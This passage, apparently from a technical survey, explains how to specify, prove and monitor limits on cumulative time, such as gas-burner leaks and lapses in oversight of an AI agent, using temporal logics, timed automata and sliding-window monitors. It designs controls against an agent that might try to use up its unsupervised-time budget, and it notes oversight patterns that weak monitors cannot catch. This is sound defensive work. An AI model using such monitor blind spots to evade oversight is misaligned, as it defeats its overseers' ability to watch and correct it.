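Fractional time bounds change the result. Bouyer and colleagues use half units to express "at least twice within the next unit" as a formula of metric temporal logic. If the two events lie in different halves of the unit, the condition is easy to state. If both lie in the first half, the second follows the first within half a unit. If both lie in the second half, the formula uses the moment half a unit before the later event, and the earlier event falls between that moment and the later event.

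*Expressive Completeness of Metric Temporal Logic* (2012) generalizes this. With fractional bounds and operators for the past and future, metric temporal logic can express everything that first-order logic (the standard logic of "for every" and "there is") can express about the order of moments and fixed distances between them. *On the Expressiveness and Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic* (2018) reports that metric temporal logic can also count events in time-stamped logs that cover a bounded period.

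None of these theorems is about accumulated time, and fractional bounds do not help with that. Suppose somebody proposes a metric formula for "oversight is off for at most six minutes of this hour", and every time bound in it is a whole number of minutes. Consider two traces:

| | Oversight off | Total in the hour | Six-minute limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace A | the first 3 seconds of every minute | 3 minutes | kept |
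| Trace B | the first 30 seconds of every minute | 30 minutes | broken |

Stretching the first 3 seconds of each minute in trace A to 30 seconds, and squeezing the other 57 into the remaining 30, turns trace A into trace B. This keeps all moments in the same order. For any whole number k, two moments that are exactly k minutes apart, or less than k minutes apart, remain so. The formula can refer only to the order of moments and to comparisons of this kind, so it is either true of both traces or false of both, and therefore gives the wrong answer for one of them.

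Using finer bounds does not solve the problem. A formula contains finitely many bounds, and if they are whole numbers or fractions, they are all multiples of some small unit. Repeating the pattern within each such unit makes the formula fail in the same way. The argument also applies to signal temporal logic, because a signal can take one value while oversight is off and another while it is on. The argument does not hold in discrete time, because a formula can have bounds as short as a single step and no pattern is finer than that.

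Chen and colleagues are therefore right that signal temporal logic cannot express a total if time is continuous. This also supports Hansen and Zhou's statement that distances between events cannot express durations.

### Averages, kernels and running sums

Several other logics also measure more than whether a condition holds. Some change only the robustness score. As Chen and colleagues explain, the usual score takes the largest or smallest value in a window, so it does not distinguish one brief glitch from repeated violations of the same size. Replacing these operations with sums makes repeated violations count for more. A logic called AvSTL averages over time within its operators. If a safety limit uses averages of margins, half an hour with wide margins can offset several minutes of violations. A limit on time should count those minutes regardless of what happens in the rest of the hour.

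*Signal Convolution Logic* (2018) replaces "always" and "eventually" with an operator for weighted shares of time. The formula ⟨k, p⟩ φ means that φ is true for at least a share p of a window, where a function k, called a kernel, weights each moment. A flat kernel weights all moments equally. One of the paper's examples requires a patient's glucose level to be at least 70 for 95% of 24 hours, which allows 72 minutes below it. In the same notation, a limit of six minutes of lapses in half an hour would be written ⟨flat<sub>[0,30]</sub>, 0.8⟩ on.

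A kernel that is not flat can weight lapses by how recent they are, whereas a sliding window counts each lapse in full until it drops out. If harm clears gradually, as gas does in a ventilated room, a kernel that rises toward the end of the window lets older lapses fade. The paper uses such a kernel to emphasize high glucose shortly before the next meal. According to Chen and colleagues, the main thing missing from the logic is an "until" operator.

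A logic with running sums is the natural choice for limits on money. In *Temporal Specifications with Accumulative Values* (2011), Boker, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Kupferman add statements that compare a constant with the sum or average of a variable since the start of the run. The variable can be a number, such as the cost of each step, or a 0 or 1 that shows whether oversight is off. A limit on the total per session is then easy to write, but sums from the start of the run do not directly give the total in a sliding window.

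### Matching the language to the limit

The choice of language also depends on whether the limit applies to intervals of a fixed length. Cumulative-time signal temporal logic uses windows of fixed length, while a limit on the share of elapsed time covers every interval of at least a minimum length. With one-second steps and a minimum of half an hour, an author would need a separate operator for each length from 1,800 to 3,599 steps. Longer intervals need no operators of their own because they divide into pieces of these lengths. In duration calculus, one formula can cover every length because ℓ stands for the length of the interval.

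A project may also need the same limit in two languages, for example if its proof tool accepts duration calculus and its monitor accepts cumulative-time signal temporal logic. The example session can be used to check whether the two versions agree, since its totals are easy to calculate by hand. Lapses of exactly the permitted length are also useful tests, because they reveal windows that are one step too long.

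The formulas in the table use minutes, except those with C, which count one-second steps. ReadOff means that oversight is off while the agent has only read access, and WriteOff means that oversight is off while it has both read and write access. In a step-by-step log, the condition WriteOff is written as off<sub>write</sub>.

| Form of limit | Suitable language | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Longest single lapse | metric or signal temporal logic | G(off → F<sub>≤5</sub> on) |
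| Total time per session | duration calculus | ∫Off ≤ 6 |
| Total in a sliding window, equal steps | cumulative-time signal temporal logic | G<sub>[0,1800]</sub> ¬C<sub>[0,1799]</sub><sup>361</sup> off |
| Total in a sliding window, continuous time | metric temporal logic with durations | G(∫<sup>30</sup>off ≤ 6) |
| Share of elapsed time | duration calculus | □(ℓ ≥ 30 ⇒ 10∫Off ≤ ℓ) |
| Burst allowance plus steady rate | duration calculus | □(∫Off ≤ 3 + 0.1ℓ) |
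| Exposure weighted by severity | duration calculus | ∫ReadOff + 10∫WriteOff ≤ 30 |
| Separate limits for each severity | cumulative-time signal temporal logic | ¬C<sub>[0,1799]</sub><sup>361</sup> off ∧ ¬C<sub>[0,1799]</sub><sup>37</sup> off<sub>write</sub> |
| Recent time counts for more | signal convolution logic | ⟨rising kernel, 0.8⟩ on |
| Money or calls per session | temporal logic with running sums | G(Sum(cost) ≤ 20) |

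## Proving that a design stays within the limit

A burner's controller could satisfy the one-twentieth limit by recording every leak and checking the share of leak time in every interval of a minute or more. It is simpler to give the controller rules about single leaks and to prove once, on paper, that these rules imply the limit.

### Two rules for the gas burner

Hansen and Zhou give the burner two such rules. Any leak stops within one second, and after a leak the burner does not switch the gas on again for thirty seconds.

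To see that the limit follows, take any interval of ℓ seconds, where ℓ is at least 60, and suppose it contains all or part of n leaks. The leaks total at most n seconds, and there are n − 1 complete gaps between them.

- With one or two leaks, the total is at most two seconds. The limit allows at least three.
- With three or more leaks, the interval has to be long enough for the gaps as well. If the leaks add up to U seconds, ℓ is at least U + 30(n − 1). The limit, 20U ≤ ℓ, therefore holds if 19U ≤ 30(n − 1). Since U is at most n, it is enough that 19n ≤ 30n − 30, which is true for every n from 3 upwards.

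The table shows how close the burner can come to the limit.

| Leaks | Shortest interval of a minute or more that contains them in full | Share of leak time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 seconds | 1/60 |
| 2 | 60 seconds | 1/30 |
| 3 | 63 seconds | 1/21 |
| 4 | 94 seconds | 1/23.5 |
| 5 | 125 seconds | 1/25 |

The tightest case is a 63-second interval that begins and ends with a leak and has a third in the middle. Leaks take up 1/21 of that interval, just within the permitted 1/20. With more leaks, the share falls towards 1/31. The 30-second wait is slightly longer than necessary, since 25⅓ seconds would be enough.

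A proof can also connect the total leak time to the danger itself. In another version of the burner's requirement, gas may leak for at most 4 seconds in any 30. In *Hybrid Systems in TLA+*, Lamport sets out to prove that this version keeps the gas concentration below a maximum. He assumes that a leak adds gas at a steady rate ρ and that gas clears in proportion to its concentration, at a rate δ. The last 30 seconds then added at most 4ρ. The 30 seconds before that also added at most 4ρ, but by now this has shrunk by a factor of at least e<sup>30δ</sup>, and so on back in time. Adding up these contributions gives

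$$\text{concentration} \;\le\; \frac{4\rho}{1-e^{-30\delta}}$$

If half the gas clears every 30 seconds, this bound equals the gas released by eight seconds of leaking. Hansen and Zhou's two rules allow only one second of leaking in any 30, which lowers the bound to two seconds' worth.

### The same rules for lapses in oversight

If each lapse lasts at most a and each gap between lapses lasts at least g, then any interval of length a + g contains at most a of lapse time. If the interval overlaps only one lapse, this holds because no lapse lasts longer than a. If it overlaps more than one, it contains at least one complete gap, which leaves at most a for the lapses.

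A longer interval of length L divides into q pieces of length a + g and a remainder r that is shorter than a + g. The most lapse time it can contain is therefore

$$M(L) = q\,a + \min(r, a)$$

An interval reaches this maximum if it starts with a lapse, every lapse is as long as the rules allow, and every gap is as short as they allow. For the burner, 63 is 2 × 31 + 1, so M(63) is 2 + 1 = 3 seconds. The two rules also keep usage within a token bucket with capacity ag/(a + g) and refill rate a/(a + g).

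A designer usually starts from the other end, with a budget B for any window of length W, and needs to know how long the gaps must be. Let k be the number of full-length lapses that fit into the budget, which is B/a rounded down. To exceed the budget, a window would have to overlap at least k + 1 lapses. It would then contain k complete gaps as well as more than B of lapse time. There is no room for this if

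$$g \;\ge\; \frac{W-B}{k}$$

For a limit of six minutes in any half hour, the formula gives these gaps:

| Longest lapse | Full-length lapses that fit into six minutes | Shortest gap |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 1 | 24 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 1 | 24 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 2 | 12 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 3 | 8 minutes |
| 1 minute | 6 | 4 minutes |

Cutting the longest lapse from six minutes to five does not shorten the gap, but raising it from three minutes to three minutes and one second doubles the gap. A lapse length that divides the budget evenly is best.

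If the oversight software normally restarts within three minutes, the software that runs the agent can follow two rules:

1. When the agent has run without oversight for three minutes, pause it until oversight returns.
2. For 12 minutes after a lapse ends, release each of the agent's actions only after confirming that oversight is on.

In this design, a lapse is a period when the agent is running and oversight is off, so pausing the agent ends the lapse even if the oversight software is still down. The software needs a timer for each rule but no record of earlier lapses.

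These rules are stricter than the limit they imply. The example session stays within the limit, and its gaps of 13 and 14 minutes are long enough. But its last lapse starts at minute 40 and lasts four minutes, so the software would pause the agent at minute 43. Two one-second lapses five minutes apart would also break the rules, although they use only two seconds of the budget.

Proofs longer than these need checking by machine. Hansen and Zhou report that when researchers checked earlier work in duration calculus with a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof, they found errors in the original proofs. Lamport warns in *Hybrid Systems in TLA+* that temporal-logic proofs that look simple by hand can be tedious to check by machine.

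### Timed automata

A program can do the whole proof for some designs, which must be timed automata. A timed automaton has a finite number of locations, transitions between them, and clocks that all run at the same speed. A transition can require a clock to be above or below some whole number, and can reset a clock to zero. A location can limit how long the automaton stays there.

The oversight design needs two locations, On and Off, and one clock x, which every transition resets. The automaton may move from On to Off only when x is at least 12, and it must leave Off before x exceeds 3. Its runs are exactly the patterns of lapses that the two rules allow.

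A program cannot try all these runs, because a clock can take infinitely many values. The usual solution is to group the values into regions. Two sets of clock values belong to the same region if the whole-number parts of the clocks agree, their fractional parts come in the same order, and the same clocks have a fractional part of zero. Values above the largest number in the automaton's conditions all count as the same, so there are finitely many regions. The automaton can reach the same regions from every set of values in a region, so a program can explore the regions instead of the individual values.

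Regions can also settle questions about elapsed time, because an extra clock can measure it. But a clock that measures accumulated time would have to stop whenever oversight was on. The grouping works only because all clocks advance together, so the order of their fractional parts determines which one reaches a whole number next. If one clock can stop, that order no longer determines which clock is next.

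Alur and colleagues point out that two runs starting in the same region can differ in whether they meet a limit on accumulated time. Suppose oversight is off and will return when the clock x reaches 1. Runs that start at x = 0.2 and x = 0.9 both start in the region between 0 and 1, but the first adds 0.8 minutes to the total and the second adds 0.1 minutes.

Their solution is to label each region with two expressions, for the least and the greatest time that can still accumulate on the way to a target. In this example, both expressions are 1 − x. The algorithm works backwards from the target. Where a transition can happen earlier or later, it uses whichever time gives the lower minimum or the higher maximum. Each expression is a sum of distances between the clocks' fractional parts, multiplied by whole numbers. These multipliers could grow forever, but their exact size no longer matters once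 they exceed the limit, so the algorithm treats all larger multipliers alike. This leaves a finite number of labels.

Alur and colleagues suggest using the method to check that a railway crossing's gate is closed for at most five minutes in any hour, given the minimum time between trains. The problem is PSPACE-complete, so the memory required grows moderately with the size of the automaton, but the running time can grow exponentially. For the oversight automaton with a second clock to measure the half hour, their formula gives an upper bound of about 760 million labeled regions. Adding another clock that counts to 30 would multiply that bound by more than 9,000.

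Many practical limits can be checked with a shortcut. Alur and colleagues describe work by Kesten, Pnueli and others on automata whose timing conditions all use "at least" or "at most", rather than "more than" or "less than". To check a simple upper or lower limit on accumulated time in such an automaton, a program need only consider runs in which everything happens at whole-number times. The oversight automaton has only timing conditions of this kind, so a program could check it in steps of one minute.

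All of this assumes that the design does not use the accumulated total. If transitions can depend on it, as in "pause the agent when its lapses reach six minutes", no algorithm can decide for every automaton whether it stays within the limit. This is a serious restriction, because a running total is the most obvious way to enforce a budget. A designer can avoid it by counting time in whole steps. The total is then a whole number from zero to the limit, which adds finitely many states.

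### Which formulas an algorithm can settle

A designer might prefer to write both the design and the limit in duration calculus and have a program decide whether the design implies the limit. Whether this is possible depends on which formulas the designer uses. A class of formulas is decidable if some algorithm can always determine, in finite time, whether at least one trace satisfies a given formula. To prove that a design implies a limit, the program checks that no trace both satisfies the design and breaks the limit.

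The table gives the results in Hansen and Zhou for formulas built with "not", "or" and chop, the operator that cuts an interval in two.

| Basic formulas | Time in equal steps | Continuous time |
|---|---|---|
| ⌈S⌉ (state S holds throughout) | decidable | decidable |
| ⌈S⌉, and ℓ = k for one fixed whole number k above zero | decidable | undecidable |
| ∫S<sub>1</sub> = ∫S<sub>2</sub> | undecidable | undecidable |
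| ⌈S⌉, ℓ = x, and "there is an x such that" | undecidable | undecidable |

If time runs in steps, the formulas in the first row can also express time limits. A one-step interval is one that no chop can divide into two shorter intervals, so a formula can count steps without using numbers. Hansen and Zhou express the limit of 4 seconds of leaking in 30 this way, and the same method would work for a limit of six minutes in any half hour. In continuous time, these formulas can describe only the order of states.

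Even decidable formulas can take a long time to check, because each nested "not" can add another exponential to the running time. In practice, specifications rarely nest "not" deeply. Hansen and Zhou report that a program verified a 3,775-character formula in about twelve minutes on a 1990s workstation.

The undecidability proofs use a simple computer with two counters. It can add one to a counter, subtract one, and test whether the counter is zero. Two accumulated durations can represent a counter. One grows with each addition and the other with each subtraction, so the counter is zero exactly when the durations are equal. A method for deciding all formulas with ∫S<sub>1</sub> = ∫S<sub>2</sub> could therefore determine, for every program, whether the machine ever stops, and no algorithm can do that.

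Proofs have a related limit. Guelev (2007) notes in *Probabilistic Interval Temporal Logic and Duration Calculus with Infinite Intervals* that duration calculus has no complete proof system of the usual kind, so for any fixed set of axioms and rules, some true formulas have no proof. Neither result prevents proving a particular design correct, as the burner example shows.

Some narrower classes of formulas cover many practical limits. One of these, the linear duration invariant, requires a weighted sum of accumulated durations to be at most a constant in every interval of at least some minimum length. The burner's limit has this form, because 20∫Leak ≤ ℓ is the same as 19∫Leak − ∫¬Leak ≤ 0. A token bucket that holds three minutes and refills at 0.1 minutes per minute can also be written this way, as 9∫Off − ∫On ≤ 30. *Deciding an Interval Logic with Accumulated Durations* (Fränzle and Hansen,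 2007) describes an earlier method that could check such invariants automatically, but only for systems whose timing rules limit how long they stay in a location before each transition. The two-location oversight design meets this condition.

Fränzle and Hansen extend automatic checking to formulas that combine several accumulated durations with chop, as long as no chop is under an odd number of negations. Without chop, only the totals matter, so the stretches of a trace can be reordered and those with the same states merged. With n states, that leaves at most 2<sup>n</sup> stretches between one chop point and the next, so if any trace satisfies the formula, a short one does.

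This condition allows "in some subinterval" but excludes "in every subinterval", which is defined by a chop under a negation. A designer can therefore describe the forbidden pattern and check whether the design can produce it. Fränzle and Hansen do this with priced timed automata, which add to a running total, called a price, for each unit of time spent in a location. An algorithm can compute the lowest price of reaching a given location, even when other prices have upper limits.

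The method accepts only upper limits on accumulated time in the forbidden pattern, and "oversight is off for more than six minutes" is a lower limit. In a window of exactly 30 minutes, however, it means the same as "oversight is on for less than 24 minutes":

$$\text{true} \frown \left(\ell = 30 \,\wedge \int \mathit{On} < 24\right) \frown \text{true}$$

The program combines an automaton for this pattern with the automaton for the design and computes the minimum number of minutes with oversight on in a 30-minute window. With lapses of up to three minutes and gaps of at least 12 minutes between them, the minimum is exactly 24, so the design never breaks the limit. The rewriting does not work for a session of unknown length, but Alur and colleagues' algorithm can check a limit on the session's total.

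### When a design keeps the limit only with some probability

The burner's rules assume that every leak stops within a second. In *Towards Model-Checking Probabilistic Timed Automata against Probabilistic Duration Properties*, Dang, Zhang and Pham model a burner that sometimes fails to light. In one version of its ignition, the flame comes on within one second with probability 0.8. Otherwise gas keeps leaking until the valve closes, at most two seconds after the leak began. The next leak starts at least thirty seconds later.

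The model assigns probabilities to failures but not to the exact length of each leak or gap. A strategy fixes whatever the probabilities leave open. Under the worst strategy, every leak lasts as long as possible and every gap lasts exactly thirty seconds. Three successful ignitions then give three seconds of leaking in 63, which is allowed. A single failure makes it four seconds in 64, or one sixteenth, which breaks the limit. The chance of no failure in three ignitions is 0.8³, so this design guarantees only a 51% chance of staying within the limit that long.

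Dang and colleagues extend duration calculus with formulas that require a property to hold with at least a given probability. They prove that an algorithm can decide whether an automaton satisfies a linear duration invariant of this kind, and whether some strategy does.

*The Odds of Staying on Budget* (Haase and Kiefer, 2014) studies budgets of cost rather than continuous time, and how hard it is to determine whether a random process stays within such a budget with a given probability. Each step has a whole-number cost, and the costs add up until the process reaches a final state.

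Suppose the oversight software restarts three times in a session. Each restart independently takes one minute with probability 0.9 or four minutes with probability 0.1.

| Total lapse time | Probability | Probability of this total or less |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 72.9% | 72.9% |
| 6 minutes | 24.3% | 97.2% |
| 9 minutes | 2.7% | 99.9% |
| 12 minutes | 0.1% | 100% |

A six-minute budget is enough in 97.2% of sessions. Someone who wants 99% needs nine minutes, although the average total is only 3.9.

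For larger processes, a program can add the cost so far to the state and calculate the probability of success from each combination. If p(s, c) is the best chance of staying within the budget from state s after spending c, then

$$p(s,c) = \max_{\text{actions}} \sum_{s',\,k} \Pr(s',k)\; p(s',c+k)$$

The sum covers each possible next state s′ and the amount k of the budget used to reach it. A run that exceeds the budget needs no further tracking, so the table has one entry for each state and each amount up to the budget. That is manageable for 1,000 calls or 360 seconds. But a budget of a billion units has only ten digits and needs a billion entries per state, so the computation can grow exponentially with the number of digits in the budget.

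Haase and Kiefer show how much of this difficulty is unavoidable. In their general problem, a condition can combine several limits on the total, such as "at most 20, or between 50 and 60".

| Process | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Random, never returns to a state | PP-complete, at least as hard as the well-known NP problems |
| Random, may return to a state | solvable with moderate memory (in PSPACE) |
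| Random with choices, never returns to a state | PSPACE-complete |
| Random with choices, may return to a state | EXP-complete, so some cases need exponential time |

For the last row, they leave open whether a single limit such as "at most 20" is easier.

One of their examples shows why the cost so far has to be part of the state. The budget is 5, and the first step costs 1 or 3 with equal probability. The second step offers a choice between a safe action, which always costs 3, and a gamble, which costs 1 or 6 with equal probability. The best plan is to take the safe action after a first cost of 1 and the gamble after a first cost of 3. This plan stays within the budget with probability 3/4. Always taking the safe action has a lower average cost but stays within the budget only half the time.

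These calculations assume that whoever chooses the actions wants to stay within the budget. Haase and Kiefer also consider the case where the budget must hold with the required probability no matter which actions someone chooses. The formula then uses the smallest value instead of the largest. In the example, the worst choices are to gamble after a cost of 1 and to play safe after a cost of 3, which gives a probability of 1/4 of staying within the budget. The complexity results for processes with choices also apply to this case.

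### Proofs about agents built on language models

No faithful automaton is known for an agent that runs on a language model. The model's next action depends on all the text it has read. An input of 100,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can be any of 10<sup>500,000</sup> texts, and nobody knows how to group these into a small number of locations that predict what the model will do.

A proof can instead cover the software around the model and assume nothing about what the model chooses. The oversight automaton takes this approach, because it has no locations for what the agent is working on. Its proof holds whether the model is careful, confused or trying to use up the budget, as long as the model can act only through the software and cannot change the timers.

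Such a proof depends on how well the automaton matches the real software. The automaton pauses the agent instantly, but a real program might check the oversight signal every ten seconds and take another five to pause it. A lapse could then last 15 seconds longer than its timer, so the designer should set the three-minute timer to 2 minutes 45 seconds. Pausing also has to stop every program the agent has started, which the designer can test separately.

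The 12-minute rule needs a similar correction. Oversight can fail just after the software confirms it and releases an action, so that action runs unwatched. Suppose the software limits each such action to five seconds and, after one such failure, pauses the agent for the rest of the 12 minutes. A half-hour window can overlap at most four of these 12-minute periods, so the designer should subtract 20 seconds from the six-minute budget before calculating the longest lapse and the shortest gap.

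An automaton has a fixed number of locations and clocks, while an agent may be able to start any number of sub-agents. To prove that the whole job stays within the limit, the designer has to either cap the number of sub-agents and divide the budget among them, or have the software apply one shared set of timers to all of them.

Past records can give reasonable estimates of how long the oversight software takes to restart. Estimates of how likely a model is to choose an action that uses much of the allowed time are much less reliable, because that probability can change with the task, the instructions or the model version. The designer can therefore treat restart times as random and assume the model makes the worst possible choices. If the resulting probability of staying within the limit is too low, the designer can restrict the actions that the software lets the model choose from.

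## Monitoring the limit while the agent runs

A monitor checks the actual run, so it can catch a breach that a proof about the design ruled out by assumption. But it can only use the trace so far, and for some limits no finite trace is enough to determine whether the run meets the limit.

### What a monitor can conclude, and when

*Time for Timed Monitorability* (Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues, 2025) uses three verdicts. A property is satisfied if it holds however the trace continues, violated if it fails however the trace continues, and undecided otherwise.

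Under the six-minute limit, the monitor can't reach a verdict on the example session until just after minute 43, when the total passes six minutes and the violation becomes permanent. Confirming that a session has kept the limit takes longer. Suppose oversight has been off for a total of three minutes by minute 56 of a 60-minute session. If it were off for the rest of the session, the total would reach seven minutes. If the total is still three minutes at minute 57, it can reach at most six, so the monitor can confirm compliance three minutes before the end. If the session's length is unknown, the monitor has to wait until the session ends.

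*Monitoring Arithmetic Temporal Properties on Finite Traces* (Felli, Montali and colleagues, 2022) splits the verdict "undecided" into "currently satisfied" and "currently violated". A limit on total time is never "currently violated", because its first breach is permanent. A limit on a share of elapsed time can switch between the two verdicts. An example is a rule that oversight may be off for at most 10% of a session, measured when the session ends, where the session's length is not fixed in advance.

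| Session clock | Verdict on the 10% limit |
|---|---|
| 0:00–11:07 | currently satisfied |
| 11:07–20:00 | currently violated |
| 20:00–25:33 | currently satisfied |
| 25:33–30:00 | currently violated |
| 30:00–41:07 | currently satisfied |
| 41:07–60:00 | currently violated, then final when the session ends at 11.7% |

If the session had a fixed length of 60 minutes, 10% would be six minutes, and the violation would be final just after minute 43.

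For an agent that runs indefinitely, an author might limit the long-run share of time without oversight, meaning the value that share approaches as the run continues. No finite trace can show whether the agent meets this limit. Whatever happened during the first year, oversight could then stay off for good, and the share would approach 100%, or stay on for good, and the share would approach zero.

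A monitor can still report an estimate. *Quantitative and Approximate Monitoring* (Henzinger and Saraç, 2021) compares two monitors for a server. Tracking the longest response time takes two counters, and the reading can only rise. Tracking the average response time takes three counters and division, and the reading can keep rising and falling. The share of time without oversight behaves like the average and may never settle. If oversight is off for one minute, on for two, off for four and so on, the share keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds.

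*On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* sets out the current theory, in which a property is violation-monitorable if some monitor never gives a wrong verdict and detects every violation in finite time. A property is satisfaction-monitorable if a monitor can do the same for satisfaction, and complete-monitorable if it is both. A formula of metric temporal logic is complete-monitorable if all its operators have bounded time intervals, however deeply they are nested. The five-minute rule, G(off → F<sub>≤5</sub> on), has an unbounded outer "always" and is only violation-monitorable.

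The paper's logics time the gaps between events and do not add up durations, so its theorems do not cover cumulative limits. Its definitions apply to them without change:

| Requirement | Can a monitor detect every breach? | Can it confirm compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| At most six minutes off in a 60-minute session | yes | yes |
| At most four minutes off in any thirty, with no end date | yes | no |
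| At most ten hours off in the agent's lifetime, with no end date | yes | no |
| At some point, the agent has completed 100 hours under oversight | no | yes |
| Long-run share of at most 10% | no | no |

Grosen and colleagues use a weaker definition, under which a property is monitorable if every finite trace has some continuation that settles it. The rule "no lapse exceeds five minutes, and the long-run share without oversight is at most 10%" meets this definition, because a six-minute lapse at any time would settle that the rule had been broken. But if oversight alternates between four minutes off and one minute on, the long-run share without oversight is 80%, and no monitor can ever report the breach. A safety limit should therefore be checked against the stricter definition. If this rule instead capped the share without oversight at 10% of every interval of at least 30 minutes, a monitor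 would detect every breach.

### One counter for a total

To monitor a total, a program stores the combined length of all finished lapses and the start of the current one, if there is one. It then follows three steps:

1. When oversight goes off, note the time and set a timer for the remaining budget.
2. When oversight comes back on, cancel the timer and add the lapse to the total.
3. If the timer runs out while oversight is still off, report a breach.

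| Minute | Event | Finished lapses | Timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | oversight off | 0 minutes | set for minute 16 |
| 12 | oversight on | 2 minutes | canceled |
| 25 | oversight off | 2 minutes | set for minute 29 |
| 26 | oversight on | 3 minutes | canceled |
| 40 | oversight off | 3 minutes | set for minute 43 |
| 43 | timer runs out | 3 minutes | breach a moment later |

The log has no entry between minutes 40 and 44, so a monitor without a timer, which ran only when a new entry arrived, would report the breach a minute late. Grosen and colleagues point out that a verdict can change just because time passes. For properties given as deterministic timed automata (those in which there is never more than one possible transition), they show how to compute the shortest time before a conclusive verdict is possible. For a breach of a limit on total time, this is the remaining budget. At minute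 26, three minutes remain, so the monitor doesn't need to check for a breach before minute 29.

### A queue for a sliding window

The formulas for window limits in the previous sections cover the half hour that starts at each step. A monitor that waited for the whole window before evaluating such a formula would report its result half an hour late. Ulus (2026), in *Online Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic Using Sequential Networks*, argues that a monitor should use only formulas about the past when someone has to act on its output. Keeping track of all possible futures can take exponential effort, and a delayed result may come too late. A window limit is easy to rewrite as a formula about the past, because the half hour that ends now contains the same lapses whether the formula is evaluated at its start or its end.

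To check a limit of four minutes in any thirty, the monitor keeps a queue of the times when oversight went off and came back on:

1. Add each change to the back of the queue as it happens.
2. Remove a lapse from the front once it has ended at least 30 minutes ago.
3. Add up the lapses in the queue. Count only the part of the oldest one that lies within the last 30 minutes and, if a lapse is in progress, its length so far.

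| Minute | Lapses in the queue | Off during the last 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10–12 | 2 minutes |
| 26 | 10–12, 25–26 | 3 minutes |
| 40 | 10–12, 25–26, one starting | 3 minutes |
| 42 | 25–26, 40 to now | 3 minutes |
| 43 | 25–26, 40 to now | 4 minutes |
| 44 | 25–26, 40–44 | 5 minutes |
| 56 | 40–44 | 4 minutes |

The session exceeds this limit just after minute 43, at the same moment as it exceeds the six-minute total. At minute 40 only one minute of the allowance is left, but the breach is still three minutes away. Between minutes 40 and 42 the time counted in the window stays at three minutes, because the first lapse leaves the window as fast as the third one fills it. A timer for a window therefore has to account for when the lapses in the queue will leave the window.

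From minute 56, usage is back at the limit, but the session has already broken the rule and cannot return to compliance. The monitor should report both current usage and whether a breach has ever occurred.

### How much the monitor has to store

| Form of limit | What the monitor stores |
|---|---|
| Longest single lapse | start of the current lapse |
| Total per session | total of finished lapses, start of the current one |
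| Burst allowance plus steady rate | contents of the bucket, time of the last change |
| Total in a sliding window | every change within the window |
| Share of every interval of at least m | one balance, its lowest value up to m ago, and every change since then |

To check the share limit in the last row, which is 10% here, the monitor keeps a balance that rises by 0.9 for each minute with oversight off and falls by 0.1 for each minute with it on. The balance is higher at the end of an interval than at the start exactly when oversight was off for more than 10% of that interval. The agent has therefore broken the rule if the balance is higher than it was at some moment at least m minutes ago. With m set to 30 minutes, the balance in the example session is −1 at both minute 10 and minute 40, so the session breaks the rule as soon as the third lapse begins and the balance rises above −1.

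The window needs more memory than the other forms because the monitor has to subtract each old lapse at the right time. Checking whether something happened at all takes less memory. *Efficient Runtime Monitoring with Metric Temporal Logic* (Gunadi and Tiu, 2013) describes a monitor for Android phones, where apps can generate thousands of events an hour. It shows that conditions such as "this happened within the last ten seconds" need only one stored time per operator, because only the latest occurrence matters. A simpler method, which expands every time interval into its parts, would produce about 2.5 quadrillion formulas for a policy with two nested ten-second intervals measured in milliseconds. At one bit each, they would take up about 300 terabytes.

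For lapses in oversight, an exact queue stores two timestamps per lapse and is usually small. The queue becomes large if the monitor has to count millions of calls, or if a faulty connection makes the oversight signal flicker.

### Approximating a window with an exponential histogram

*Maintaining Stream Statistics over Sliding Windows* (Datar, Gionis and colleagues, 2002) gives a method that needs far less memory but returns an approximate count. The method treats the log as a stream of zeros and ones and estimates how many of the last N entries are ones. Here, a one could stand for a second with oversight off.

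The method groups the ones into buckets. For each bucket it stores only the number of ones, which is a power of two, and the time of the latest one. For an error of at most 10%, it works as follows:

1. Each new one starts a bucket of size 1.
2. If there are more than 11 buckets of size 1, or more than six of any larger size, merge the two oldest buckets of that size into one of double the size. This may make another merge necessary.
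3. When the latest one in the oldest bucket has left the window, delete that bucket.
4. To estimate the count, add up all the buckets and subtract half of the oldest.

Recent ones are in small buckets and old ones are in large buckets. Only the oldest bucket can extend beyond the window, so, as *Sketch-based Querying of Distributed Sliding-Window Data Streams* (2012) explains, all the error comes from that bucket. If C<sub>1</sub> is the size of the newest bucket and C<sub>j</sub> the size of the oldest, the merging rule ensures that

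$$\frac{C_j}{2\,(1+C_1+\dots+C_{j-1})} \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

The numerator divided by the 2 is half the size of the oldest bucket, which is the largest possible error. The sum in brackets is the smallest possible true count, since at least one entry in the oldest bucket is still inside the window. The relative error is therefore at most ε.

Suppose the oldest bucket holds 32 seconds and the newer ones hold 330. The true figure is between 331 and 362 seconds, and the estimate is 346. *Sublinear Sketches for Approximate Nearest Neighbor and Kernel Density Estimation* (2025) describes this estimate correctly in words, but its printed formula subtracts the oldest bucket from the total and then halves the result, which would give 165 seconds here.

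With a limit of 360 seconds, this monitor cannot determine whether the agent has broken the rule. A cautious operator can compare the limit with the sum of all buckets, which is 362 seconds here, instead of with the estimate. The monitor then catches every breach, but it can raise a false alarm once true usage exceeds 300 seconds.

The histogram's memory grows with the square of the logarithm of the window's length, and Datar and colleagues prove that no method with the same accuracy can use substantially less. For a half-hour window in one-second steps, the histogram takes about 800 bits and a plain record of every second takes 1,800, so the saving is not worth the trouble. For a one-year window in millisecond steps, the histogram takes about a kilobyte, while a plain record takes almost four gigabytes.

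Histograms can also estimate sums, such as the total money spent. According to *Efficient Summing over Sliding Windows* (2016), the additional memory grows with the logarithm of the largest single amount, so allowing much larger payments requires little more memory.

### Tracking the range of possible robustness

The methods so far report how much time an agent has used. Chen and colleagues instead monitor the robustness of formulas in their cumulative-time logic. For "at least four of these seven steps are good", the robustness is the fourth-largest of the seven steps' margins. While steps remain, the monitor keeps a range for this value. It calculates the lower end by giving every remaining step the worst possible margin, and the upper end by giving each the best possible one.

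The earlier example required a signal x to exceed 1 at four or more of the steps from 2 to 8. If x always lies between −5 and 15, the margin x − 1 lies between −6 and 14. The ranges for the two example signals narrow as follows:

| After step | Signal A | Signal B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −6 to 14 | −6 to 14 |
| 5 | 1 to 6 | −5 to 6 |
| 6 | 2 to 6 | −5 to 1 |
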